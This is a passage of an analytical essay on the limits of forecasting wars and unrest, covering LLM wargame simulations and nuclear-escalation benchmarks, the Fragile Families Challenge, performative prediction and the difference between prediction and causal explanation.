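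When Lamparth and colleagues described the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths, the models' choices did not change significantly. This is the worst result for anyone who wants to simulate a particular leader. The simulated players also rarely disagreed with one another, even when the prompt required them to discuss the matter, which the researchers call a "farcical harmony". A cabinet simulated this way would lack the arguments that often decide what a real cabinet does.

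Newer models may well play roles better than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now very old, but Payne's games with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash give some reason for doubt. Each model played both the cautious President Alpha and the risk-taking Premier Beta, and kept its distinctive style in both roles. Payne offers this as evidence that the Cold War setting did not dictate the results. It is a drawback for an analyst who wants to learn about Premier Beta, because she may mostly be seeing the habits of Claude or GPT.

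### Benchmarks without right answers

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think-tank, and the company Scale AI have tested models on a much larger set of foreign-policy decisions. In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) used 400 expert-written scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. They put different countries into the same scenarios to produce 66,473 questions, which they gave to seven models. For each question, a model had to recommend one of two or three courses of action, such as doing nothing, making a show of force or attacking.

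CSIS's *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions* reports that Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B recommended escalation significantly more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. All the models were more likely to recommend escalation when advising the United States, Britain and France than when advising Russia or China.

The benchmark has no answer key because experts disagree about what a state should do in such cases. It measures what models advise and doesn't predict what governments do. The differences between countries would still matter in a simulation. If an analyst had one of these models play both Washington and Moscow, Moscow might look calmer simply because of how the model answers.

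A successor from the same two organisations covers nuclear policy. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) put 151 scenarios to eight newer models. They asked every question five times, with the options in random order, and collected about 380,000 answers. This time the models chose nuclear threats or strikes least often, on average, when they advised the United States. The two benchmarks used different models, scenarios and options, so the results don't contradict each other. But a ministry that had adjusted its simulations to correct for the 2025 country pattern might have made them worse.

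Some of the differences between countries may be realistic. Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, and a quarter of the sampled answers for China mentioned its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. Without a human comparison or a record of real decisions, the benchmark can't show whether the differences reflect this kind of knowledge or prejudice.

When each escalation prompt was repeated five times, the model gave the same answer every time for only 43% of the prompts. For 24%, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Two analysts could therefore give the same model the same prompt and disagree about whether the simulated government threatened a nuclear strike.

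### What makes a simulated government escalate

People have long feared that models are too warlike. Lamparth and colleagues cite early American efforts to replace human wargame players with computer models, where play became more "rational" and the use of nuclear weapons increased. Rivera and colleagues found that all five language models they tested escalated at first, sometimes suddenly. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), Xu and colleagues got similar results from 12 newer models in 2025.

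Other experiments show how much the result depends on the set-up. The scores in the table use different scales, so readers can compare only the two figures within a row.

| What differed | What the researchers measured | Results | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or strike | ERNIE 8%, GLM 23% | Jensen and colleagues |
| The country advised | The same, averaged over eight models | United States 10%, North Korea 31% | Jensen and colleagues |
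| The language of reasoning | Nuclear launches by Claude Sonnet 4.6 | English 93%, Japanese 37% | Touchent |
| A deadline | GPT-5.2's typical highest step on a ladder that ends at 1,000 | Without 175, with 900 | Payne |
| An instruction to think about de-escalation | Average escalation score of a small Mistral model | Without 6.37, with 2.76 | Elbaum and Panter |

Touchent tested the language effect with a game in which only one side has nuclear weapons. That side is already winning, and a launch would guarantee victory without retaliation. The prompt was always in English, and only the language in which the model had to reason changed. When Claude reasoned in Japanese, it often brought up the moral cost of a launch, which the prompt never mentions. Its launch rate in English was unstable, since it launched in only 40% of runs when given no instruction about how to reason. Five of the nine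 models launched in most runs whatever the language. These percentages each come from 30 runs of a game whose rules make a launch the best move, so they are not estimates of what Claude would advise in a real crisis.

The deadline result comes from Payne's 21 games. On each turn, each side predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of its eight games with a deadline. Payne acknowledges that the deadline games also had different storylines, so time pressure may not explain the whole change. GPT-5.2 twice reached all-out nuclear war, but both times a random "accident" built into the game had escalated its chosen action to that level.

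No model in these games made a concession, although the list of actions included eight, from a minimal one to complete surrender. Payne suggests that training may have discouraged surrender, or that the models thought any concession would ruin their reputation. A simpler explanation is that conceding usually meant losing territory, because on each turn the side that escalated more gained territory in proportion to the gap. The models could see this from earlier turns. No people played the game, so we cannot tell whether they would have conceded more.

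Elbaum and Panter argue that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature because the models' tendency to escalate is easy to reduce. In their simulations, an instruction of under 50 words cut escalation by 57%, and lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's output is, cut it by up to 48%. They tested one small model, with ten simulations per setting, and did not measure whether the countries that escalated less still achieved their aims.

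Their argument has some force for a model that gives advice, because a government can decide how cautious it wants its adviser to be. But the same result is a problem for a model that stands in for an adversary. If one added sentence can more than halve the aggression of a simulated Iran, the analyst could learn very little about Iran from the original level.

### A convincing transcript is not a test

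Experts who read a simulation may find it entirely believable. Payne's models produced about 780,000 words of reasoning, which discussed credibility, reputation and closing windows of opportunity much as strategists do. Models are trained on a great deal of writing about strategy, so they can produce such arguments whether or not the conclusion is right, and readers tend to trust fluent answers. In one game, GPT-5.2 had repeatedly threatened more than it did, so Gemini forecast that it would stick to conventional forces on the final turn. The reasoning was sensible, but GPT-5.2 chose a nuclear campaign.

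To validate a simulated leader, an agency would need decisions that the real leader made after the model's training ended. It would write the profile from material that predates those decisions, settle the model, prompt and number of runs before the test, and count how often the simulation made the same choice as the leader. It would then compare that score with the scores of a simple rule, such as "he will do what he did last time", and of a country specialist. Repeating the test with reworded prompts, reordered options and another language would show whether the simulation's choices depend on how the question is asked.

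Such a record would grow slowly, because a president may face only one expelled ambassador in a term. An agency can pool decisions by many leaders, but this shows how well the method works on average, not whether it represents this president accurately. The comparison with 107 experts is a useful partial check, although experts in a game are themselves stand-ins for people with real power and fears.

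### Simulation without prediction

Many people who run wargames don't expect them to predict anything. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) describes how governments and teachers have long used them to explore scenarios, try out responses and practise decisions under uncertainty. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) likewise uses models to study how communication or the number of great powers affects conflict, without claiming that the models behave like real leaders. Payne compares his games to the stylised examples of Herman Kahn and Thomas Schelling, who shaped nuclear strategy without data from nuclear crises. He adds that simulation is useful only if researchers check it against known patterns of human reasoning.

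The argument is strongest when staff can judge an idea on its own merits. Suppose the simulated president answers the expulsion of his ambassador by closing a border crossing in one run out of 50, and nobody at the ministry had thought of that. Officials can look up how much trade uses the crossing and whether the embassy depends on it for supplies, without having to believe that the chance of closure is 2%. Staff can also use a model to play out scenarios that senior people would refuse to play, as the American officers did before Pearl Harbor.

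Whether models widen the range of options is less certain. Jensen and colleagues reran some of their nuclear questions with "None of the above" as an extra choice, and the models chose it in 40 of 136 answers. Most of the alternatives they proposed were close to a listed option, often combining two options or adding conditions to one. A ministry that used Payne's games to list an adversary's possible moves would get a list with no concessions. Its staff can partly make up for this by adding the missing moves and starting some of the runs from them.

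## How far social behaviour can be predicted

When forecasts of protests or wars keep failing, a government can buy more data or commission a better model, but this wastes money if nobody could have predicted the events. Chadefaux (2017), in *Conflict forecasting and its limits*, argued that researchers knew too little about whether such failures could be fixed. If they come from data, models or assumptions, forecasts should improve step by step. But some aspects of conflict may always remain unpredictable.

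### Three sources of error

Suppose the foreign minister asks again whether mass protests will break out within 30 days. (The numbers are invented.) In past months when the public news looked as it does now, protests followed 30% of the time, so the best forecast anyone can make from that news is 30%. If an event follows with probability q and the forecaster says p, then:

expected Brier score = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

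If q is 0.3, the term q(1 − q) is 0.21 whatever the forecaster says. A forecaster with a poor model who says 60% adds (0.6 − 0.3)² = 0.09, which brings the average score to 0.30.

Now suppose the embassy could find out whether union leaders have privately agreed to march. In half of these months they have, and protests follow 50% of the time. In the other half they haven't, and protests follow 10% of the time. A forecaster who knew this and used it well would average 0.17. The original 0.30 therefore has three parts:

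| Source of error | Amount | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| A poor model | 0.09 | A better model, or more past cases to fit it to |
| Missing data | 0.04 | Finding out what the union leaders have agreed |
| Events that have not happened yet | 0.17 | Nothing anyone can learn today |

Irreducible error is the error that would remain with the best possible model of the available information. It depends on the event, what the forecaster knows and how far ahead she is looking. It is 0.21 for a forecaster who has only the public news and 0.17 for one who also has the embassy's report. No one can know today whether a policeman will shoot a marcher next Tuesday, but the answer will be in the news by that evening.

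Nobody can observe q in real life or calculate these amounts from a record of past forecasts without it. Researchers have had to estimate them indirectly, mostly in areas with far more data than war.

### What 160 teams could not predict

One way to test how far social behaviour can be predicted is to give many researchers the same problem, so that no single team's poor model can explain a bad result. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues did this in the Fragile Families Challenge, which they describe in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). The challenge used data from a long-running study of American families with a child born around 2000. For each of 4,242 families, the teams received 12,942 variables from the child's birth to age nine, including interviews with parents and teachers, test results and notes on the home.

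The teams predicted six outcomes at age 15, such as the child's school grades and whether the family had faced eviction. They saw the outcomes for half of the families and predicted them for the rest. The organisers measured accuracy with R², where 0 means no better than predicting the average for everyone and 1 means a perfect prediction.

Across 160 teams, the best R² was about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Many teams used complex machine learning, but the best entries were only somewhat more accurate than a regression with four variables. Three of these were the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the child's birth, and the fourth was the outcome itself, or something close to it, measured when the child was nine.

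The teams used a wide variety of methods, yet their predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes, and they failed on the same families. Poor modelling is therefore a less likely explanation for the errors, though still a possible one. The other explanations are missing data and irreducible error, which the Challenge could not separate. According to Princeton's public affairs school (Princeton SPIA, 2020), the sociologist Sara McLanahan, one of the organisers, thought that either luck plays a major role in people's lives or social scientists' theories lack important variables.

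For a yes-or-no outcome, R² is the proportion by which the Brier score improves on a base-rate forecast. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV)*, which proposes another measure, points out that R² values are hard to compare when one outcome is much rarer than another, as with eviction (6% of families) and job training (23%). A model with a low R² can still give useful alarms. The invented conflict model that caught 8 of 10 onsets has an R² of only about 0.10.

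The Challenge gives governments good reason not to assume that a very large dataset must contain the answer, but it doesn't show that wars are as hard to predict as a teenager's grades. Some attacks may be easier to predict, because an army has to move troops and fuel first and satellites can detect some of that movement. New civil wars may be harder, because a model may have only a hundred or so past cases to learn from, while the teams in the Challenge had outcomes for about 2,000 families.

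### Forty families explain themselves

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to find out what the algorithms had missed (*The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, 2024). They deliberately included many children whose grades were far above or below the most accurate algorithm's prediction.

Some of the likely reasons for the prediction errors arose only after the last data used for the predictions had been collected. A girl whom the researchers call Bella had a happy childhood, but then her father died and her mother became depressed. A boy they call Charles attended an online school and spent one term working in the basement, where he often played video games. The study happened to record his grades for that term. They averaged 1.75 on a scale from 1 to 4, against a prediction of 3.15, and recovered when his mother ended the arrangement.

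In other cases the study had failed to collect information that existed at the time. Lola's elderly neighbour got her ready for school every morning while her mother was in difficulty, but no survey question covered this. The survey did ask Hennessey how close she felt to her mother, but the lowest answer available was "not very close", which was too mild to describe a home where the two fought physically and her mother sometimes threw her out.

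These are explanations after the fact, so they can't prove that the father's death or the neighbour's help caused the grades. The interviews also didn't turn up a short list of missing variables that would have made the predictions much better, which is a reason to doubt that the next dataset will solve the problem.

Lundberg and colleagues argue that adding more cases reduces the error that comes from a poor model, but not irreducible error. Adding more variables does reduce irreducible error, but it can make the model worse, because the number of possible combinations of values grows exponentially. Even if all 12,942 variables had only two values each, there would be more combinations than people who have ever lived. Conflict forecasters are in an even worse position, because an agency can add satellite images and social-media posts every year but cannot add past wars for the model to learn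 from.

Lundberg and colleagues expect better predictions when an outcome's past value is a good guide to its future, or when the horizon is very short, such as a day. The first condition holds for a continuing war but not for a new one, which leaders usually want to know about much more than a day ahead.

Language models may recover some of the information that a table of variables omits. *Large language models predict cognition and education close to or better than genomics or expert assessment* (2025) used essays by people born in Britain in 1958, and its predictions rivalled those from genetic data or experts. A forecasting system may likewise find useful information in a thousand articles that no analyst has turned into numbers. However, the study covers only one British generation, and an essay cannot include events that happen after it is written, such as a death.

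### Before and after a cascade starts

Twitter once offered nearly ideal conditions for studying how behaviour spreads. In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (Martin, Hofman and colleagues, 2016), researchers tried to predict how many people would retweet a link, using only information available before anyone posted it. They had 852 million tweets by 51 million users from February 2015, and they trained their models on the first three weeks and tested them on the last.

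Models that used only a tweet's content had an R² below 0.05. On the tweets with the fullest information, the best model had an R² of 0.48, leaving more than half of the variation unexplained. The most useful variable was how often people had retweeted the user in the past, which alone predicted almost as well as all the variables together.

The researchers then built a simulated world in which they could know everything relevant in advance. Links spread like an infection through a network of 7 million users, and the researchers set how infectious each link was. They ran every starting situation 1,000 times and found that identical starts led to cascades of different sizes. When all links were equally infectious and the settings resembled Twitter, a forecaster with perfect knowledge could reach an R² of at most 0.93. When infectiousness varied by 15% from link to link, the limit fell to 0.60,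 even though the forecaster knew each link's exact value.

R² fell further when the forecaster's knowledge was imperfect. In one set of simulations, it dropped from 0.8 to below 0.6 when the error in the forecaster's estimate of infectiousness rose from 20% to 30%. Martin and colleagues concluded that the realistic limits of prediction are probably close to what they had achieved on the real data. But the exact figures depend on their simplified network, and R² is sensitive to a few very large cascades.

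The 0.48 figure can't be carried over to wars, because a retweet takes little effort and an invasion takes months of planning. But in both cases, forecasting whether something will take off is different from forecasting how far it will go once it has. Martin and colleagues call the second kind of forecast "peeking" and point out that many impressive claims about predicting popularity depend on it. For example, a film's opening weekend lets a studio estimate total takings quite well, but teaches it little about how to make a successful film.

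The EMBERS system missed the start of the protests in Brazil in June 2013 but predicted their growth. Forecasts of a protest's growth can help a minister decide whether to evacuate an embassy, but they don't show that the system would have warned her before the first march.

### One list of songs, eight different charts

Nobody can rerun history to check whether an uprising would still have happened if the week before it had gone slightly differently. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, avoided this problem by running the same small music market eight times. They invited 14,341 people, mostly from a website for teenagers, to listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked.

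Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers used their choices to measure each song's appeal. They divided the other participants at random into eight "worlds" and also showed them how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Every count began at zero.

In all eight worlds, popular songs were more popular and unpopular songs less popular than among participants who chose independently. Which songs became hits also varied from world to world. Both effects were stronger in a second experiment, where participants saw the songs listed in order of popularity. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

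The songs and the starting counts were identical, and the participants were alike on average. A forecaster who knew more about the songs or the participants therefore still could not have predicted which chart a given world would produce. The charts differed because early choices, some of them accidental, influenced later ones. This is path dependence, where the result depends on the order in which things happen.

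People who are thinking of joining a protest watch one another too. In a well-known example from 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter described 100 people in a square, each of whom will riot once enough others are rioting. One needs nobody else, the next needs one other rioter, the next needs two, and so on up to 99. The first person starts, the others follow in turn, and all 100 riot. If the only change is that the person who needed one other rioter now needs two, the first person riots alone and nobody joins. A survey of the two crowds would find almost exactly the same average willingness to riot.

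In December 2010 the Tunisian street vendor Mohamed Bouazizi set himself on fire, and protests spread from his town across the Arab world. Another Tunisian vendor had set himself on fire in Monastir that March, but no national uprising followed. The explanations given afterwards for why Tunisia was ready to revolt would also have applied in March. An analyst could reasonably have warned that anger was widespread and that a small incident might set off an uprising, but could not have known which incident it would be.

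In the experiment, a song's appeal still limited how far it could rise or fall, and a country's institutions and economy probably limit the chance of an uprising in the same way. But choosing a song is much easier than facing armed police, so the experiment is an imperfect guide to uprisings. It is even less relevant to wars that a few people decide on in private, because in an uprising, as in the experiment, many people react to one another.

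Frank, Goud Collins and colleagues (2012), in *Security in the Age of Systemic Risk*, apply similar ideas to international politics. They describe it as a complex adaptive system, in which the results of many people's actions feed back and change what those people do next. In such a system, a small event can have effects that last for decades. They therefore want governments to rely less on prediction and more on constant contact with other states, to learn quickly when something changes. They compare this to the immune system, which keeps general defences ready and learns from each infection. The comparison is suggestive, but they do not test whether governments that work this way are surprised less often.

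Davis, O'Mahony and colleagues (2018) are less pessimistic. In *Priority Challenges for Social and Behavioral Research and Its Modeling*, a RAND study for DARPA, they argue that complex adaptive systems are chaotic only in some conditions, and that in others a degree of prediction and influence is possible. An adviser would then need to judge which condition a country is in before deciding how much weight to give a forecast, and that judgment is itself hard to check.

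### The case for modest expectations

In *Predicting armed conflict*, an essay in *Science*, Cederman and Weidmann (2017) asked whether it was time to adjust expectations. According to a short summary by the University of Konstanz, they think conflict prediction is inherently difficult because world history is fundamentally complex and data are limited in quality and availability. They conclude that prediction is possible, but only within a very limited scope.

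Cederman and Weidmann also compare political violence with events such as earthquakes. Geologists can map where earthquakes are likely but can't predict the day one will happen. Conflict is harder to predict in one respect, because governments, weapons and political movements change, while the physics of a fault stays the same for centuries. Such change can make a model less accurate over time, as happened with the Task Force's model.

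*Forecasting Civil Wars* describes the field's progress as substantial and argues strongly that forecasters need theory. A theory may indicate which relationships in the data are likely to last. But the article also notes that some of the most prominent theories of conflict have performed remarkably badly as predictors, so a model based on theory still needs to be tested.

A nine-year test supports their moderate position. Hegre, Nygård and Landsverk (2021), in *Can We Predict Armed Conflict?*, compared forecasts made in 2011 with what happened from 2010 to 2018. They judged the forecasts meaningful and reasonably accurate. The model did better on major wars than on low-level conflict, and it missed some important regional shifts. Hegre had helped make the original forecasts, but they were already public, so he could not adjust them afterwards.

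Much of this success probably comes from predicting that existing wars will continue. Vesco and colleagues also found some predictable signals of change over a period of months, but they expect a limit to accuracy because conflict is inherently uncertain.

A minister could reasonably ask for a list of the countries most at risk over several years, or for the likely scale of a war already under way. She should doubt any prediction that gives a date for a peaceful country's first uprising.

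### Forecasts that change the event

A performative forecast changes the probability of the event it describes, because people act on it. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton gave the example of a sound bank that fails because depositors hear a rumour that it is about to fail and rush to withdraw their money. He called this a self-fulfilling prophecy. In 1936 he had described the opposite effect. Marx's prediction that workers would grow ever poorer helped to spread trade unions, which slowed that trend.

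*Leading the Herd astray* reports an experiment on this in another online music market, with 12,207 participants. The researchers secretly reversed the popularity ranking, so that unpopular songs looked like hits. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. The market as a whole did not come to match the reversed ranking, partly because the very best songs regained their popularity.

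Public warnings of war can affect people they are not aimed at. In the winter of 2021–22 American officials repeatedly warned that Russia might soon invade Ukraine, partly to deter it. The warnings did not prevent the invasion, but before it began, President Zelensky complained that they were causing panic and hurting Ukraine's economy.

A published forecast can be correct even if people react to it, as Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954). The forecaster must know how people will react, and the reaction must be continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast causes only a small change in behaviour. Under these conditions, at least one forecast will still be correct after people have heard it.

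Suppose that mass protests have a 60% chance if nobody publishes a forecast. A published forecast p makes the police prepare and some marchers stay at home, so the true probability becomes 0.6 − 0.5p. A government that publishes 60% lowers the true chance to 30%, and its forecast is wrong. A self-consistent forecast must equal the probability it produces:

p = 0.6 − 0.5p, so 1.5p = 0.6 and p = 0.4

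Only a forecast of 40% stays accurate once it is published. If the government did not know the formula, it might still reach 40% by trial and error, using the rate of protests it observes after each forecast as the next forecast. It publishes 60% and observes protests 30% of the time, so next it publishes 30%. The true chance rises to 45%, then falls to 37.5% after the next forecast, and continues to swing around 40% by smaller and smaller amounts.

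Machine-learning developers do much the same when they retrain a model on data that its own use has affected. Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic and colleagues analysed this process in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a model performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that result from its own use. They proved that repeated retraining produces such a model if people's reactions are weak enough and the measure of error has a suitable mathematical form.

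A stronger reaction can prevent this. If the true probability were 0.9 − 1.25p, the self-consistent forecast would again be 40%. But a government that began with 50% would move to 27.5%, then to 56% and then to 20%, getting further from 40% each time, so retraining would not lead it to the correct forecast.

Perdomo and colleagues also showed that a stable model need not be the most accurate one possible. Suppose officers are more likely to join a coup if they expect it to succeed, so that a public forecast p makes the coup's true probability 0.1 + 0.8p. The self-consistent forecast is 50%, with an expected Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better). Announcing that the coup is certain raises its true probability to 90% and gives an expected score of 0.10. Announcing that it is impossible lowers the probability to 10% and gives the same expected score. A forecaster paid only for accuracy would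 therefore do better by announcing either extreme than by giving the self-consistent forecast.

In other cases no published forecast can be right. Suppose the police deploy only when the forecast reaches 50%, and that deployment cuts the chance of protest from 60% to 20%. If the forecast is below 50%, the police stay away and the chance is 60%, so the forecast is too low. If the forecast is 50% or more, they deploy and the chance is 20%, so it is too high. Grunberg and Modigliani's result does not apply here because the police response changes abruptly at 50%.

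Keeping the forecast secret does not solve this, because the problem arises even if only the police chief sees it. A more gradual response would solve it. If the likelihood of deployment rises evenly from zero at a forecast of 40% to certainty at 60%, a forecast of about 47% is self-consistent. The forecaster could also give the chief two numbers, 60% without a deployment and 20% with one. This is more useful, but it requires a claim about the deployment's effect, which records of past protests may not support.

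### Warnings that prevent the event

Suppose the forecaster in the police example gives a 60% chance of protest in each of 100 similar cases, and the police deploy every time. Protests follow in 20 cases. The other 80 count as false alarms, even though the police prevented protests in about 40 of them. Precision is 20%, but it would have been about 60% if the police had ignored every warning.

The Brier score is misleading in the same way. By warning of 60%, the forecaster can expect a score of 0.32. If she says 49% each time, the police never deploy, protests follow in 60 cases and her expected score is 0.25, which is better. An agency that rewarded its forecasters only for low Brier scores would be encouraging them to keep quiet. (Whether the police should be preventing these protests at all is another matter, and a "prevented" march may simply mean that they have arrested its organisers.)

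This can also distort later forecasts. When developers add these 100 cases to the training data, the model is retrained on 80 cases in which calm followed strong warning signs. It then gives those signs less weight and forecasts a lower probability of protest. As a result, the police stay at their stations and the protests return.

The opposite mistake is to count every false alarm as a success. In the spring of 1973 Israel raised its military readiness after warnings of an Egyptian attack, and no attack came. The alert may have deterred Egypt, or Egypt may not have been ready to attack. A supplier whose warnings rarely come true has an interest in claiming that they prevented what they predicted.

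An agency can partly separate these cases if it records what officials did after each warning, and when. Warnings that nobody acted on give a cleaner measure of accuracy. EMBERS's scores are unusually helpful because it was only a research project, so its warnings probably had little effect on the protests. A system that police use every day has no record of ignored warnings unless someone withholds some of them, which would be hard to justify if lives were at risk.

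### Adversaries who know about the model

People whom a government is watching may have good reason to mislead it, and they can do so by giving a model false signs or hiding real ones. The children in the Fragile Families study, by contrast, were not trying to fool the researchers.

EMBERS's planned-protest model relied on dates, retweets and a list of phrases. Anyone who knew this could have invented a march, retweeted the call from two dozen fake accounts and perhaps drawn the police to the wrong square. Real organisers could have avoided the listed phrases, passed on the date by word of mouth or disguised it in a hashtag like Mexico's #1Dmx.

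An adversary can also distort the record that analysts learn from. During 1973 Egypt repeatedly mobilised troops and held exercises near the Suez Canal. When it mobilised again that autumn, Israeli analysts took this for another exercise, and Egypt attacked on 6 October. A statistical model trained on the earlier months could have made the same mistake, because no mobilisation in its data had been followed by an attack. More data of that kind would have increased the model's confidence without improving its accuracy.

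It takes less effort to deceive a language model that searches the web. An adversary can publish the same false report on many sites, and the model may treat the copies as independent confirmation.

This complicates Roff's argument that developers should disclose their assumptions and data. Disclosure lets outsiders find errors, but it also shows adversaries which signs to fake. The danger is small for a risk model such as ViEWS, because few governments would change their infant mortality rate to influence a forecast. It is much greater for a system that searches for particular words. Agencies can give more weight to signs that are expensive to fake, such as stocks of fuel and ammunition near a border. This protects them only partly, since Egypt's troop movements were real and costly.

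### Have the systems of 2026 reached a ceiling?

In September 2026 The Economist asked whether forecasting has limits that neither people nor AI can pass. The Croatian newspaper Jutarnji list carried the article as *Stižu superprognostičari* (2026) ("The superforecasters are coming"). Some limit must exist, since nobody can be certain of a decision that a president has not yet made, but it is much harder to tell how close today's systems are to that limit.

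The best AI systems are now about as accurate as professional forecasters. Both may have reached the limit of what can be predicted, or they may have similar scores because they read the same public news and miss the same things. The 160 teams in the Fragile Families Challenge also made similar predictions, but their agreement did not show whether better data would have helped.

Forecasters' scores don't show how much their forecasts could improve. Suppose, for illustration, that people and machines both average a Brier score of 0.15 on a set of questions. If the best possible forecaster with the same information would score 0.14, almost no improvement is left, but if that forecaster would score 0.08, nearly half of the error is avoidable. Forecasts can be well calibrated in either case. Martin and colleagues cite an earlier Twitter model whose predictions were almost perfectly right on average,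 although it explained only about a third of the variation between individual cascades.

The evidence for a ceiling would be stronger if accuracy on equally difficult questions stopped improving for several seasons while the models and their sources of information kept improving. The results so far don't look like that, because the professionals' lead over the bots shrank quickly between 2025 and 2026. If the bots now clearly surpass the professionals, then the professionals' accuracy was not the limit, but if the two stay level, a plausible explanation would still be that both lack the same information.

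The limit on how accurate forecasts can be also varies by question. AI systems have the most room to improve where the relevant facts are public but few people have read them, as with local election results published in Amharic. They have much less room where the outcome depends on a secret decision, and almost none where it depends on an accident that has not happened yet. The limit is lower for forecasts further into the future.

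Tournaments also don't test what happens when people act on a forecast. A bot's forecast of the oil price or an election usually has little effect on the result, but a government buys a forecast to act on it. If police respond to a system's warnings of protests, their response can change whether the protests happen, so the system's record of predicting them could get worse even as its tournament results improve.

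## What a forecast does and does not tell a decision-maker

Suppose forecasters with a well-calibrated record tell the foreign minister that there is a 45% chance of mass protests in the neighbouring capital within 30 days. She now knows how likely the protests are, but not why people would march or whether her government could make a march less likely. Advisers can easily fail to separate these questions. An adviser who writes "rising bread prices point to unrest" may mean that prices help to predict unrest, that they cause it, or that cheaper bread would prevent it.

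### Predicting without explaining

In *To Explain or to Predict?*, Shmueli (2010) describes how researchers use the same statistical tools differently to explain and to predict. To explain, they start with a theory about abstractions such as anger or poverty, choose measurable variables to represent them, and test whether the data fit the theory's proposed causes. To predict, they need only the measurable variables and a formula that works on new cases. Many social scientists assume that a model that explains well must also predict well, but they seldom check. Shmueli reports that a search of 1,072 papers in two leading information systems journals found 52 empirical papers that made predictive claims, of which only seven built or tested predictions properly.

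An incomplete model can predict better than the correct one. In *Prediction Policy Problems*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015) imagine a regression that estimates the effect of one input as 1 ± 0.001 and the effect of another as 4 ± 10. Suppose the second effect really is 4. When that input has the value 1, using this estimate adds 10² = 100 to the expected squared error, while leaving the input out adds only 4² = 16. A forecaster should therefore leave it out, even though it is a real cause. For the same reason, politics may still play a part in war even though the conflict model that used only past patterns of conflict predicted nearly as well as ViEWS.

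A prediction can be accurate without explaining anything. Hofman, Sharma and Watts, in *Prediction and explanation in social systems*, cite a study of 50,000 mobile-phone users who, in any given hour, were in their most-visited location 70% of the time. Anyone who predicts that Jane will be in her usual place will be right about that often, without knowing whether she goes there to work or to look after her mother. People can also make good sense of an event afterwards that nobody could have predicted. Hofman and his co-authors point out that "understanding" can mean either the feeling of having made sense of something or success in predicting it, and that neither guarantees the other.

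*Future Directions Workshop on Causal Prediction of Human System Dynamics* (Pentland, Fefferman and colleagues, 2025), the report of a workshop sponsored by the US Defense Department in May 2025, notes that wars are getting longer and lists several possible reasons, including great-power competition, new military technology, rising incomes in poor countries and better communications. A forecaster can extend the trend without deciding which of these reasons is right, but a government that wants shorter wars has to decide.

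### Umbrellas and rain dances

Kleinberg and his co-authors contrast two people who are both thinking about rain. One faces a drought and wonders whether to pay for a rain dance. The other sees clouds and wonders whether to take an umbrella to work. The first needs to know whether dancing causes rain, and the second only whether rain is likely. They express the difference in a formula for how an action changes someone's payoff:

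dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀(Y) + ∂π/∂Y × ∂Y/∂X₀

Here π is the payoff, X₀ is the action and Y is the outcome, such as rain. The term before the plus sign is the direct value of the action. An umbrella's direct value depends on how much rain falls, so estimating it requires a prediction. The term after the plus sign is how much the outcome matters multiplied by how far the action changes the outcome, and estimating that requires causal knowledge. Only the prediction matters when deciding whether to carry an umbrella, because an umbrella has no effect on rain. A rain dance doesn't keep anyone dry directly, so its value depends on whether it affects the rain.

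Kleinberg and colleagues studied hip and knee replacements among older Americans to show how much good better predictions can do. The operation is painful and takes months to recover from, so it is wasted on a patient who dies soon afterwards. The researchers trained a model on records from before the surgery and used it to rank other patients by their risk of dying 1 to 12 months after it. Only 4.2% of all patients died in that period, but among the riskiest 1% more than four in ten did. A doctor can use this ranking without knowing what makes these patients frail. The researchers left out deaths in the first month because the surgery might have caused them, and they wanted an example in which the decision does not affect the outcome being predicted.

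Sending embassy families home is mainly a way to prepare for unrest, while pressing the neighbouring government to cut fuel prices is an attempt to make unrest less likely. But many government actions both prepare for an event and change how likely it is. If the evacuation becomes public, protesters may conclude that foreigners expect the government to fall, and more of them may march. A minister who treats the evacuation purely as a precaution is assuming that this effect is small.

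Some doctors distrust any prediction model that isn't causal. Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025), in *Precision psychiatry*, reply to an article which claimed that such models may be futile or even harmful. They consider this claim overstated because the models are meant to estimate a patient's risk, not the effect of changing a risk factor. The same defence applies when an agency uses forecasts to decide which countries its analysts should read about, but not when someone treats the model's inputs as a list of things to change.

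### A good predictor can be a bad lever

Suppose the minister's government lends money to the neighbour and can attach conditions to the loan. Her analysts study 200 past months and find that emergency bread subsidies are one of the best predictors of mass protest. (All the numbers are invented.) Protests followed in 12 of the 30 months with a subsidy (40%) and in 14 of the other 170 (about 8%). These figures don't show that the subsidies encourage unrest, but an adviser could easily read them that way and conclude that the lender should insist on ending the subsidies.

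The analysts then divide the months by how tense the country already was.

| | Months | Months followed by protests | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tense, with a subsidy | 30 | 12 | 40% |
| Tense, without a subsidy | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| Calm, without a subsidy | 160 | 8 | 5% |

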